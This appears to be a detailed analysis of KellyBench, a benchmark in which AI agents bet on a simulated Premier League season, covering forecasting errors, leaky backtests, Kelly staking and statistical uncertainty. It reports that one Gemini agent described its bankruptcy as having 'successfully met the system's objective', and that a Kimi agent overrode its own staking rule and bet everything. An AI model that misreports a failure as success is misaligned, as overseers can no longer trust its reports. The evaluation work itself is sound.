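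GPT-5.4 found two partial solutions. In one run, it gave its model an input for the share of a club's last twenty matches played in the Championship, which distinguished promoted clubs from the rest. Another model had a separate input for each club but ignored clubs that weren't in its training data, so its predictions for Luton relied on its other inputs, including the bookmaker's odds. Grady and colleagues call this an elegant "non-solution" because it avoids a false edge but doesn't help find a real one.

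An agent could have built a more general method from the match data. It could have found more than 80 earlier promotions by comparing each season's clubs with the previous season's, then calculated how promoted clubs usually did in their first season. It could have used that average as the starting point for all three promoted clubs and adjusted it as results came in.

### Draws and outsiders

Agents also systematically misjudged the chances of draws or outsiders in 22 of the 25 runs. GLM-5, for example, gave every match a 25% chance of a draw, so every draw at odds above 4.00 looked profitable. But bookmakers offer such high odds mainly when one team is much stronger than the other, which is when a draw is least likely. The agent therefore saw the largest edges on the draws whose chances it overestimated most.

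The 2023–24 season was also unusually bad for anyone backing draws. Grady and colleagues report 82 draws, against a historical average of 97, and 3.28 goals per match, against 2.67. More goals usually mean fewer level scores. A forecast based only on the data supplied in August could not have predicted the shortfall, though the models may have seen the season's results in training. An agent could have lowered its estimate of the draw rate somewhat as the season went on.

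An error of the same size in the probability also distorts the edge more for outsiders than for favourites, because the edge is the probability times the odds, minus one. Overestimating a team's chance by 3 percentage points adds 6 points to the apparent edge at odds of 2.00 and 30 points at odds of 10.00. An agent that ranks bets by their edge will therefore pick many outsiders, even if its probabilities for them are as accurate as those for favourites.

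### Misleading backtests

A careful backtest could have revealed many of these errors, but in 7 of the 25 runs the agent let match results leak into its backtest or forecasts.

The most extreme example was the backtest return of 9,858% in Claude's most profitable run. The leak came from a calibration tool, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often the predicted results occur. The agent fitted the tool to all of its training matches and then tested the strategy on the same matches. A random forest can come close to memorising the matches it was trained on, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. A return that large was reason to doubt the backtest, but the agent used the strategy anyway.

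Even a backtest without leaks can mislead an agent that tries many strategies and keeps the best, because some will do well by luck. In one run, GLM-5 found a strategy that had returned 2.62% in a backtest and used it without checking it on matches it had set aside. Grady and colleagues also describe a model that chose its inputs by how much they improved forecasts on validation matches. None of the inputs it added helped on later matches.

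The developers attribute the models' weaker predictions partly to changes in football. The recent data include the 2019–20 and 2020–21 seasons, when pandemic restrictions affected crowds, so patterns from those years may not have lasted. The experienced human modeller had the same data and rejected more than 250 features, while most agents did little to check whether their inputs worked consistently from season to season.

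### Unused player data and borrowed odds

Almost all the agents ignored the player statistics and relied on simpler team data. The player statistics would have been especially useful for promoted clubs, since an agent could have looked up how their new signings had performed elsewhere. Bookmakers know about these players too, so using the data might have reduced the agents' errors without giving them an edge.

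Some agents used the bookmaker's odds as inputs instead. This can improve a forecast, but if the model mostly reproduces the probabilities implied by the odds, with some random error, the agent may mistake that error for an edge over the bookmaker. Claude's agents recognized that using the odds this way was circular but did not fix the problem.

Benter also used the odds, but he first built a separate model from other data, then estimated how much weight to give the model and the odds. Hubáček and Šír go further and train their model to make different errors from the market's. When an agent feeds the odds into its model from the start, however, its forecasts will tend to share the bookmaker's errors.

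### Learning during the season

Grady and colleagues write that in most runs the agent fitted its model once and never updated it, but their table of failures lists this problem in only 7 of 25 runs. They don't explain the discrepancy. They may have defined an update differently in the text and the table, since an agent can revise a team's Elo rating after each match without changing the formula that turns ratings into probabilities.

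Refitting the formula usually makes little difference within a season. If an agent trained it on ten seasons, or 3,800 matches, half a season adds only 190 matches, or 5%. New results are more useful for judging individual teams, especially promoted ones. An agent can also change its whole approach, which only the strongest models did. In one run, Claude reduced its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses.

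Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average and static runs lost 70.0%, but this gap largely reflects the difference between strong and weak models. Grady and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's adaptation as full, Claude's and GLM-5's as partial, Gemini's as minimal and Kimi's as absent. The models' average returns follow the same order, although Claude did much better than GLM-5 despite having the same rating.

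Comparing runs by the same model gives mixed evidence on whether adapting helped. Gemini and GLM-5 did better than their own averages when they retrained after every matchday, but Claude never adapted in its best run, and GPT-5.4 kept switching between betting rules in its worst run.

The Claude run that recovered from £135 to £219 is the clearest example of an agent adapting well. It replaced its original model, which relied on how often home teams win in general, with a Poisson model. This was better than retraining the original model, because retraining probably would not have removed that reliance.

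The agent also blended the new probabilities with the odds, which counteracts the selection effect because it reduces the largest disagreements most. Blending alone would not have been enough. Even with 80% of the weight on the odds, the agent's original estimate for Burnley would still have implied an edge of about 40%. The recovery may have been partly luck, but the agent had found and corrected a real fault.

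GLM-5 often found what was wrong with its predictions but didn't fix it. In its best run, its reports on its own mistakes also identified poor forecasts for promoted clubs as a problem. By the time it wrote that home wins were happening less often than it predicted, its bankroll had fallen to about £97. It might have corrected the draw estimate just by replacing the fixed 25% in its program, but it only became stricter about which bets to accept.

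The harness condenses the history, after which a report saved as a file is useful only if the agent reopens it, so the harness may have contributed to this. Grady and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In the World Cup test, too, models that labelled more of their wrong picks as incorrect did not necessarily bet better. Ding and colleagues asked each model to assess its forecasts after the matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 86% of its wrong picks as incorrect. ChatGPT labelled only 36% as incorrect and most of the others as partially correct, yet it earned 8p per pound staked, compared with about 4p for Gemini.

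### The sophistication score

The developers used their 52-point checklist to judge strategies separately from returns, which depend partly on luck. It has 45 criteria, but they published only four, so that future models could not learn the rest:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Uses Kelly staking | 1 for full Kelly, 2 for fractional Kelly |
| Lets team strengths change over time | 1 for Elo ratings or an average that favours recent matches, 2 for a state-space model |
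| Treats promoted clubs differently | 1 |
| Corrects for the risk of false positives | 1 |

A state-space model represents a team's strength as a hidden quantity that changes gradually over time. After each match, it updates its estimate of that strength and the uncertainty of the estimate. A false positive is a pattern that looks useful in past data only by chance.

Claude scored 26.5% on average, or about 14 points. GPT-5.4 scored 22.3%, GLM-5 17.3%, Kimi 12.7% and Gemini 8.8%. The experienced human modeller's strategy scored 73.1%, or 38 points, though the modeller may have used methods similar to those of the experts who helped write the checklist.

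Runs with higher scores tended to have better returns. Grady and colleagues describe the relationship as moderate and statistically significant. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points ended in ruin, compared with about 55% of those that scored 0 to 5.

Part of this relationship is built into the checklist, as the developers acknowledge, because careful staking earns points and also directly reduces the risk of ruin. They could recalculate the relationship without the staking criteria to find out whether better forecasting methods also improved returns. Outsiders cannot do this while most of the checklist is secret.

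The models also rank differently by score than by returns. GPT-5.4 scored lower than Claude but lost less, and Kimi scored higher than Gemini but lost more. Kimi's agents wrote some good programs that they never used properly, so the quality of their plans did not predict their results very well.

### Trials with extra help

The models may have scored low because the developers failed to bring out what they can do, a problem known as under-elicitation. The developers ran three trials with Claude Opus 4.6 that are relevant to this possibility, but each had only three runs.

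The research library did not improve Claude's average return or sophistication score. The main change was that Claude used the outdated Dixon–Coles model more often. Grady and colleagues suggest that the models may be poor at judging which research matters.

The Claude Code harness did not help either, but judging by the labels on the developers' chart, these runs also included the library of papers. Harm from one could therefore have hidden a benefit from the other.

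When Claude was given the checklist, its sophistication score rose to 55.0% and its average return rose to −0.7%. The higher score is unsurprising because the agent could see how to earn points. The return improved by about ten percentage points, but this could be chance. Claude's returns without the checklist varied so much that an average of three runs would have a standard error of about 14 points.

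The checklist trial shows that Claude could carry out about twice as much of the experts' advice when told what to do. Its ordinary score reflects what it chose to do without guidance. The score is therefore a fair measure of how well Claude handles an open-ended task, but it underestimates what an expert could achieve by giving Claude detailed instructions.

The trials don't show whether several agents sharing the work would do better. An agent whose only job was to compare the program with the plan might have noticed GLM-5's uncorrected draw estimate or the leak in Claude's backtest.

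A system like AlphaEvolve, which generates many programs and keeps improving the best ones, could find better forecasting methods, but it would also be more likely to choose one that had only been lucky. Suppose it tested 100 unrelated strategies on a past season, each placing 380 bets at odds of 2.00 with an expected loss of 5p per pound staked. The best of them would typically show a profit of about 8p per pound. The system would therefore have to test its final choice on matches it had not used in the search.

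## Bet sizing, bankroll management and ruin

A wrong probability costs an agent money only when the agent bets on it. An agent whose forecasts were less accurate than the odds could not expect a profit under any staking rule, but the size of its stakes could determine whether it lost a tenth of its bankroll or all of it.

Losses caused by poor bet sizing are hard to separate from losses caused by poor probability estimates, because the Kelly rule uses the estimated probability to calculate the stake. A direct test would replay the probabilities from every run with the same small stake on each bet. Grady and colleagues report no such test, so the best evidence comes from individual bets and from how runs failed.

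### The stake on Burnley

On the opening day, Claude Opus 4.6's model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, mostly because it relied too heavily on how often home teams win. At odds of 8.00, that is an edge of 0.401 × 8 − 1 = 2.208, or about 220%. Dividing by the net odds of 7 gives a full Kelly stake of 31.5% of the bankroll. A quarter of this is 7.9%, or £17.35 out of £220, and the program staked £17.

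Suppose the bookmaker was right instead. The odds implied a 12.5% chance for Burnley, but the implied probabilities of the three results added up to 105.9%, so removing the margin leaves 11.8%. After this bet alone, the bankroll would be £339 if Burnley won and £203 if they did not. The expected change in its logarithm is

0.118 × ln(339/220) + 0.882 × ln(203/220) ≈ −0.020

so the bet shrank the bankroll by about 2% in expected log terms. By the agent's own probability, the same bet would have increased it by 12.5%.

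The table shows what other fractions of the Kelly stake would have done.

| Staking rule | Stake | Expected log growth if Burnley's chance is 40.1% | Expected log growth if it is 11.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | £69.39 | +24.0% | −19.7% |
| Half Kelly | £34.70 | +19.5% | −6.4% |
| Quarter Kelly, as staked | £17 | +12.5% | −2.0% |
| A twentieth of Kelly | £3.47 | +3.2% | −0.2% |

Only about a fifth of the 2% comes from the bad odds. At the bookmaker's probability, a £17 bet loses 94p on average, or 0.4% of the bankroll. The other 1.6 points come from the size of the swings, which a smaller stake would have reduced sharply.

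The agent's staking formula was correct. The stake was large only because the probability was so wrong. If the model had given Burnley a 15% chance, the same formula would have produced a stake of £1.57.

Quarter Kelly protects against moderate errors. The £17 bet would have had zero expected log growth if Burnley's true chance had been 15.7%, so the agent's estimate could have been two and a half times too high before the bet was expected to shrink the bankroll. By the bookmaker's estimate, the agent's was 3.4 times too high.

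### Several bets on one match

The agent also staked £6 on a draw and £5 on under 2.5 goals, bringing the total to £28, or 12.7% of the bankroll. The next table shows the bankroll after each possible outcome.

| Result | Two goals or fewer | Three goals or more |
|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | £339 | £328 |
| Draw | £236 | £225 |
| Manchester City win | £203 | £192 |

The agent would make money if Burnley won or drew and lose money if City won, however many goals were scored. In effect, it had placed a single bet against City, the reigning champions, whose odds implied a 71% chance of winning. City won 3–0, and the agent lost the full £28.

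The program had calculated each stake without accounting for the other two bets. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021), a review of staking methods, describes a more general approach. The bettor lists every possible combination of results, works out the bankroll after each, and chooses all the stakes together to maximise the expected logarithm of the bankroll.

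An approximation shows why the stakes depend on one another. For small changes, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so expected log growth is roughly the expected profit minus half its variance. Take two bets with the same edge m, the same variance v per pound staked and a correlation of c between their profits. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of the bankroll on each, growth is about

g ≈ 2mf − (1 + c)vf²

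which is highest at

f = m / ((1 + c)v)

So the stakes barely change when the bets are unrelated (c = 0) and halve when the bets always win or lose together (c = 1), as described earlier. If one bet tends to win when the other loses, c is negative and both stakes should be larger, because a win on one partly offsets a loss on the other.

The Burnley match had both kinds of link. A draw usually means few goals, so the draw and under-2.5 bets tended to win together. In the earlier example of a Dixon–Coles forecast, with averages of 1.5 and 1.0 goals, about four-fifths of draws have two goals or fewer. The correlation between the two bets in that example is about 0.3, which would cut each of two otherwise equal stakes by almost a quarter. Jacot and Mochkovitch (2023) extend the Kelly rule to bets like these in *Kelly criterion and fractional Kelly strategy for non-mutually exclusive bets*.

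The home win and the draw could not both happen, so a bet on one hedged a bet on the other. Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, shows that the best stakes for such bets are larger when calculated jointly than when calculated separately, and that they can include bets with a negative edge. At the agent's probabilities, the full joint stakes are 34% of the bankroll on Burnley and 18% on the draw, compared with 32% and 11% when calculated separately. A quarter of the joint stakes is about £19 on Burnley and £10 on the draw.

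More sophisticated mathematics would therefore have worsened the agent's results that day. If the bookmaker was right, the expected log loss on these two bets rises from about 2.2% with the agent's actual stakes to 2.8% with the larger ones. Whelan finds more generally that when the odds reflect the true probabilities and include a margin, bettors who wrongly believe they have an edge lose more with the joint solution than with the simple rule.

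### Thirteen bets on one day

Adding up stakes calculated separately for different matches is also dangerous. Full Kelly stakes on thirteen bets at odds of 2.00, each with an apparent edge of 10%, total 130% of the bankroll, and even quarter-Kelly stakes total 32.5%.

In one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ruined runs, the agent bet 38% of its bankroll on the second matchday, although its thirteen bets averaged only 2.9% each. Its program combined Elo ratings with a logistic regression and required no minimum edge, so it could place bets that looked barely profitable or worse.

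The thirteen bets could not all have been independent. Twenty clubs play ten matches in a round, and one had already taken place on the opening day, so at most nine were left. At least four of the bets must have been on a match the agent had already bet on.

Uhrín and colleagues point out that spreading money over several matches normally reduces risk, because some bets win while others lose. This reduces the risk from bad luck but not from errors in the model, since an agent that overrates home advantage overrates every home team playing that day. The agent also can't notice the error between bets, as it could if it placed the same thirteen bets on different days. Thorp generally cut his blackjack stakes when he played more than one hand at a time, even though he knew the odds far better than anyone can know them in football.

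Even if all thirteen bets on the second matchday had lost, the agent would have kept 62% of the bankroll. Grady and colleagues describe an unrecoverable decline after that day, so the agent must have lost the rest in later bets.

### Staking rules that agents wrote but did not use

In 9 of the 25 runs, the agent placed its bets without the Kelly rule or any other principled method of setting stakes. In 7 runs, it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never called it when betting. Grady and colleagues allowed a run to count in more than one category, so the two groups may overlap.

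The most costly case was a Kimi K2.5 run. The agent had written a short, correct function that took the probability, the odds and the bankroll and returned a quarter of the Kelly stake, or zero if the edge was negative. But it kept formatting its tool calls wrongly and never used the function when betting. One malformed call staked £251, or 98% of the bankroll, on the match between Burnley and Luton.

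These figures imply that the agent had about £256 before the bet, so it was 16% ahead. At odds of 2.00, even the full Kelly rule calls for a 98% stake only when the bettor is 99% sure of winning. The agent did not size this bet with its own function, which could never have returned more than 25% of the bankroll.

KellyBench only rejects stakes larger than the bankroll, so a stricter check outside the model could have stopped the bet. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked a play currency on yes-or-no predictions. The paper recommends checks outside the model after a much smaller error. In three runs, a model planned stakes about 0.2% larger than its bankroll, although it had tracked its wins and losses correctly. Some models in that test sized their bets sensibly, and Qwen 3 Max Thinking behaved most like a disciplined Kelly bettor.

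A company that gave an agent real money would normally limit each bet to, say, 10% of the bankroll. In KellyBench, such a limit would hide a model's tendency to bet too much, which is one of the failures the benchmark is meant to find.

In its profitable run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a less obvious bug that calculated stakes from a fixed £200 instead of the current bankroll. By the end of the season, when the agent had about £294, its stakes were about a third smaller than they should have been under its own rule. Grady and colleagues call the flaw critical, but in this run it happened to make the betting more cautious, limiting both the agent's gains and the amount it could lose in a bad week. If the agent had started by losing, the same bug would have kept its stakes too high as the bankroll shrank.

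GPT-5.4 also discussed the Kelly rule without using it, but its simple percentage stakes did less harm. It had the best average return, even though earlier research had found informal staking methods inferior to formal ones. In their review, Uhrín and colleagues count staking a fixed fraction on any favourable odds as an informal method.

One possible reason is that formal methods stake more when the estimated edge is larger, which helps only if bets with larger estimated edges are actually better. In KellyBench, large estimates were often the agents' largest mistakes. Staking a fixed percentage ignores the size of the estimate, so a mistake like the one about Burnley costs no more than any other losing bet.

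### How a bankroll reaches zero

A bettor who always stakes the same fraction f of the current bankroll at net odds r has, after S wins and F losses,

W = W₀ × (1 + rf)^S × (1 − f)^F

where W₀ is the starting bankroll. As long as f is below 1, every factor is positive, so W can become very small but never zero. An agent that started with £220 and staked 8% of what it had left could lose 120 bets in a row, one on every matchday, before its bankroll fell below a penny.

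According to Thorp, the risk of ruin from a minimum bet is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the bankroll. KellyBench accepts any positive stake, and one Kimi run bet a tenth of a penny at a time, so the simulation's rules did not force the bankruptcies that ended six of the 25 runs.

| Model | How the agent staked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Thirteen bets on the second matchday, with no minimum edge | Lost the rest of the bankroll in later bets |
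| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accepted bets with an estimated edge as low as −10% | Kept checking the matches after going bankrupt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | £10 at a time | Never updated its model or ran its Kelly code |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98% of the bankroll in one malformed call | Had been ahead before the bet |
| Kimi K2.5 | Overrode its own Kelly calculation | Staked everything it had left on its last bet |
| GLM-5 | Quarter Kelly | Lasted until matchday 76 |

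Four of these runs clearly broke the Kelly rule. Staking everything removes the protection of betting a fraction, and the Kelly stake on a bet with a negative estimated edge is zero. The Gemini run that accepted an edge of −10% was placing bets with an expected loss, by its own estimates, of 10p per pound staked.

A £10 stake is only 4.5% of a £220 bankroll, but it does not shrink as the bankroll does, so it becomes a tenth of the bankroll at £100 and half at £20. A bettor with no skill might start with £220 and stake £10 at odds of 2.00, with a 47.5% chance of winning each bet. Their chance of going bankrupt would be about 12% within 120 bets and about 57% within 360, Gemini's average number of bets. Staking 4.5% of the current bankroll on the same 360 bets would typically leave them with about 30% of their money.

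The Gemini agent that used these stakes described its bankruptcy as having "successfully met the system's objective".

The GLM-5 run is the hardest to explain, because quarter Kelly never stakes more than a quarter of the bankroll on one bet. Several large bets on the same day could have used the whole bankroll, and so could a minimum stake in the agent's program once the bankroll was small enough. Grady and colleagues do not say which happened.

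Models outside KellyBench also go bankrupt more often when they choose their own stakes. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models gamble with either a fixed bet of $10 or any amount from $5 to $100. Each model went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of its games with fixed bets and in 5% to 72% with variable bets. After a loss, the share of their remaining money that the models bet rose by 58% with variable bets and by 10% with fixed bets, where it rises only because the balance has fallen.

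Part of that difference comes from the higher limit, since a $100 bet can ruin a player faster than a $10 bet, whoever chooses it. In KellyBench, choosing a stake freely is hard to distinguish from following a rule, because an agent can rewrite its rule at any time. Still, the Kimi agent made the kind of choice a fixed rule prevents when it abandoned its Kelly calculation and staked everything.

About 55% of the runs with the lowest sophistication scores ended in ruin, compared with 8% of those with the highest, but these groups are small. In a group of a dozen runs, for example, a single bankruptcy is a rate of 8%, and one more would double it.

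### What kept money in the bankroll

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the only models to avoid ruin in every run. Both used staking rules based on a small share of their current bankroll, so their stakes would shrink as they lost money.

Claude used fractional Kelly, which is also the usual choice elsewhere. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents in financial markets, says that most implementations of the Kelly rule use the fractional version because the full rule is very sensitive to estimation errors. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) says that half Kelly is popular among gamblers.

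Staking a fraction of the Kelly amount can turn a losing strategy into a winning one if the bettor has an edge. Hubáček and Šír give an example in which a bettor with a real information advantage loses money at full Kelly, because the bets are too large, and makes money at half Kelly with the same forecasts and odds. Without an edge, a lower fraction only slows the losses.

Grady and colleagues credit the gain in Claude's most profitable run to cautious stakes. Cautious stakes explain why the agent's trust in a worthless backtest did so little damage, but they cannot explain the profit, which must have come from a real edge or from luck.

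A limit on each bet, like the 8% in that run, also doesn't limit the total staked on one match. The £17 bet on Burnley was 7.7% of the bankroll, so the same limit would have allowed it and the two other bets on that match. An 8% limit on the whole match would have cut the total from £28 to £17.60. Uhrín and colleagues describe another method, which sets the stakes so that the chance of the bankroll ever falling below a chosen level stays under a chosen limit. Like the Kelly rule, it relies on the bettor's own probabilities.

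Minimum stakes of £2 to £5 in Claude's programs set the size of most of its bets, which was a less deliberate form of control. With a £220 bankroll and odds of 2.00, quarter Kelly gives a stake below £5 whenever the estimated edge is below 9%, and the program rounded it up. Much of the apparent Kelly staking was therefore close to flat staking. This did little harm at £220, since £5 is only 2.3% of that bankroll, but a £5 minimum takes a growing share of a shrinking bankroll, as Gemini's £10 stakes did.

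More careful methods adjust each stake to how uncertain the forecast is. Metel tested several on horse races, using probabilities from a type of logistic regression. The best returns came from a method that sizes bets for the worst case within a plausible range of probabilities. Its stakes were much smaller than those under the standard Kelly rule. Agents that used logistic regression could have tried a similar method.

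Such methods still depend on a realistic estimate of the possible error. If Claude's program had cut each probability by a fifth to allow for error, Burnley's 40.1% would have become 32.1%, and the edge would still have been 157%. To reject the bet, the program would have had to allow for its estimate being more than three times the true probability. A simpler safeguard would have been to treat any edge above, say, 20% as a sign of a fault in the model.

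### The run that switched to penny bets

One GPT-5.4 agent measured its model's log loss at 0.974, against the market's 0.971, and concluded that it could not beat the closing odds. It bet a single penny on about 72 matchdays, 60% of the total.

The agent could not be sure that its model was worse than the market. If the model's probabilities typically differed from the market's by a tenth of their size, a gap of 0.003 would be smaller than the expected random error over a whole season of 380 matches. But the agent needed clearly better forecasts than the market's, at least on the bets it chose, to overcome the bookmaker's margin, and it had no sign that its forecasts were better.

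The agent's decision was right, given the model it had. Its 72 bets could lose at most 72p in total. If it had instead placed one bet of GPT-5.4's usual size (4% to 8% of the bankroll) on each of those days, with an expected loss of 5p per pound staked, it would have lost 13% to 25% of its bankroll on average.

The agent's task was to grow its bankroll, which it could not do with penny stakes. If its job had been to protect a client's money, it would have done well, and better than an analyst who keeps trading because the client expects trades. If every model had bet pennies from the first day, KellyBench would not have measured how well they forecast.

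One can fault the agent's timing. It could have compared its model with the market on past seasons and switched to penny bets on the first day. Or it could have kept betting pennies and spent the remaining months improving its forecasts, at almost no risk because the bets were so small. Grady and colleagues observe that even the agents that changed strategy did most of their model building at the start of the season.

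An evaluator cannot tell from the return alone whether a penny bet reflects good judgement, and has to read what the agent did before it stopped risking money. One Kimi K2.5 run also ended with tiny stakes (a tenth of a penny), but only after the agent had repeatedly declared the season over and lost most of its money.

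## How much of the ranking is luck

The 25 published returns in KellyBench reflect luck as well as skill, for three reasons. A model makes different choices each time it attempts the season. Its bets can win or lose regardless of how good they were. And all 25 runs cover the same 380 matches, so an unusual season affects every run.

### Choices, results and the season

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions soon diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even when models were set to favour the most likely word.

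KellyBench returns vary far more than SWE-bench scores, which average over 500 tasks and so even out much of the luck. Each KellyBench return comes from one long task, in which an early choice of forecasting method or staking rule can affect the whole season.

The simulation's odds and match results are fixed, so two runs that placed identical bets would get identical returns. The whole spread of Claude Opus 4.6's returns, from −44.7% to +21.5%, therefore comes from its choices. But the run with the best return was not necessarily the most skilful, because agents that choose different bets are also exposed to different luck. Claude's best run, for example, relied on a worthless backtest.

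A season can also favour one style of betting over another. The 2023–24 season had 15 fewer draws than the historical average. Someone who staked £1 on a draw in every match at odds of 4.00 would have collected £60 less than in an average season, or about 16p less per pound staked. Models that overrated draws therefore did worse than they would have in an average season. Chance alone would produce a shortfall of at least 15 draws about once in 25 seasons.

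Extra runs average out a model's choices but not the season. If σ_c² is the variance in returns due to choices and σ_s² the variance due to the season, the average of n runs over one season has a variance of

σ_s² + σ_c²/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, and the first stays the same. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated attempts. Nobody can calculate it from the published KellyBench results, because they cover only one season.

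### The Arsenal v Aston Villa bet

In GPT-5.4's best run, the £8.64 bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa at odds of 10.00 made a profit of £77.76, more than the run's total profit of £75.

Villa won 2–0 away from home, so a winning bet at such high odds must have been on Villa. Arsenal had won ten of their previous eleven league matches. Villa did not score until the 84th minute (Premier League, 2024), and their second goal came two minutes later (Sky Sports, *Arsenal vs Aston Villa*, 2024). The agent's bet would have lost if the match had stayed goalless.

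If the agent staked its usual 8% of its bankroll, a loss would have left it with about £99 instead of £186. Its bankroll then grew by 59% over the rest of the season. The same growth from £99 would have left it with about £158 at the end, a return of −28% instead of +34.1%. GPT-5.4's average return over five runs would then have been about −20%, well below Claude's −11.2% and also below the Dixon–Coles model's −15.4%.

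Removing the winning bet and keeping all the losing ones would be unfair, because an agent that backs outsiders should expect long losing streaks and an occasional large win. This one had just lost ten bets in a row. The calculation shows only that a late goal in one match was enough to decide which model came first.

### How uncertain the averages are

A standard error estimates how far an average would typically move if someone repeated the whole set of runs. Grady and colleagues do not report standard errors for the models' average returns, but their figures are enough to calculate one for Claude.

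Claude's five returns were +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8%, −44.7% and about −19%, the last calculated from the average of −11.2%. Their sample standard deviation is 24.4 percentage points. Dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of 10.9 points for the average.

Claude's average return is therefore about one standard error below zero. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −41% to +19%, so five runs do not rule out break-even, even for this one season. The interval assumes that returns are roughly normally distributed, and five runs are too few to check this.

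The table shows the same calculation for all five models. GPT-5.4 has a range because Grady and colleagues report only its best run, worst run and average.

| Model | Average return | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 25 to 34 points | 11 to 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 24 points | 11 points |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | 33 points | 15 points |
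| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 58 points | 26 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | 10 points | 5 points |

Kimi has the smallest standard error because it lost nearly everything in every run. Gemini has the largest because one of its runs gained 33.7% while three lost everything.

GPT-5.4 and Claude might break even on average, but that possibility is not evidence that they can forecast football, since bettors normally lose money because of the bookmaker's margin.

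### Why the leader changed in April

Claude led GPT-5.4 by about 2.6 points in early April, when each model had three runs, but GPT-5.4 led by 3.3 points once each had five. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is at least 16 points, so chance could easily produce a swing of about six points.

A standard error calculated from three runs is itself very uncertain, so the first three runs could also have made Claude's average look too precise. If they were Claude's middle three, as the matching averages suggest, their standard error was only about 5.5 points, and adding the other two, which were more extreme, doubled it.

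General Reasoning would need nearly 900 runs each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.3 points between them at the usual 5% significance level. At $2,000 per run, that would cost about $3.5 million.

Benchmarks with many tasks need far fewer runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which it took about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The study's own experiment is more like KellyBench because it repeats a single coding task and measures the result on a continuous scale. It used 52 runs for each combination it tested, about ten times as many as KellyBench.

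### The developers' significance tests

Grady and colleagues compared the models' matchday returns, measured as changes in the logarithm of the bankroll. They pooled the matchdays from each model's five runs, up to 600 per model, and applied the Mann–Whitney test. This test takes every possible pair of returns, one from each model, and counts how often the first model's is higher. If the models did not differ, each would have the higher return about half the time. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if there were no difference.

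Comparing five models in pairs takes ten tests, so at least one difference could easily look significant by chance. The developers corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine, and so on. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude was not significant (corrected p = 0.209). Both models were significantly better than Kimi and Gemini. Claude was also significantly better than GLM-5 (p = 0.010), but GPT-5.4's advantage over GLM-5 was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.057). The tests found no significant differences among GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi.

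Pooling a model's five runs overstates the certainty of these results, as Grady and colleagues acknowledge, because the runs cover the same matches. If two runs bet on Burnley on the same day and Burnley lose, both bets lose, and the second loss adds little information. If returns on the same matchday had a correlation of 0.5 between any two runs of a model, the 600 values would carry about as much information as 600/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 200 independent ones.

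The test also compares typical matchdays rather than total profits. An agent that backs outsiders may lose a little on nine matchdays and win a lot on the tenth, so it could rank poorly in the test and still make money. This may be why Claude beat GLM-5 more convincingly than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.4 had the better average return.

A more cautious check, not in the KellyBench paper, is to apply the same test to the final returns, with five values per model. The p-values in the last column are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

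| Comparison | Developers' p-value, from matchdays | Pairs of runs won by the first model | p-value from final returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 v Kimi K2.5 | below 0.001 | 25 of 25 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 v Kimi K2.5 | 0.002 | 25 of 25 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 v GLM-5 | 0.010 | 22 of 25 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 v Gemini 3.1 Pro | below 0.001 | 21 of 25 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 v Gemini 3.1 Pro | below 0.001 | 20 of 25 | 0.14 |

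This check has little power. With five runs per model, the lowest p-value it can produce is 0.008, which would rise to 0.08 after correcting for ten comparisons. With the three runs from early April, the lowest possible p-value was 0.10 before any correction.

Still, the evidence that Kimi is worse than the top two models is strong. Its best run lost 77.7%, while the worst run by either of the top two lost 44.7%. Many of Kimi's failures, such as garbled commands, also had nothing to do with which teams won.

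The evidence against Gemini is weaker than the developers' p-values suggest, because its best run beat all of Claude's. Its bankruptcies are some further evidence against it. If Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 were equally likely to go bankrupt, there would be about a 2% chance that all three bankruptcies in their 15 runs were Gemini's. So GPT-5.4 and Claude were probably better than Gemini and GLM-5 over this season, but the results are not enough to rank GPT-5.4 against Claude or to put the other three in a reliable order.

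### Simulated seasons for Claude

The developers also used a hierarchical bootstrap, which creates artificial results by resampling real ones. For each simulated season, they picked one of Claude's five runs at random and drew returns from its matchdays, so some days could appear several times and others not at all. About 33% of the 50,000 simulated seasons ended in profit.

This estimates how often a single Claude run would make money, so it doesn't directly measure whether the average return is above or below zero. Making money that often also doesn't require skill, because someone who staked 1% of the bankroll on each matchday at odds of 4.00, with an expected loss of 5p per pound staked, would finish ahead about a third of the time.

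The bootstrap accounts for some of the luck in which days went well and for the differences between Claude's five runs. It cannot include strategies Claude did not try in those runs or match results that did not happen in 2023–24. Because it draws each day separately, it also ignores any tendency for bad days to follow one another, such as when an agent keeps using a faulty model.

### The human profit

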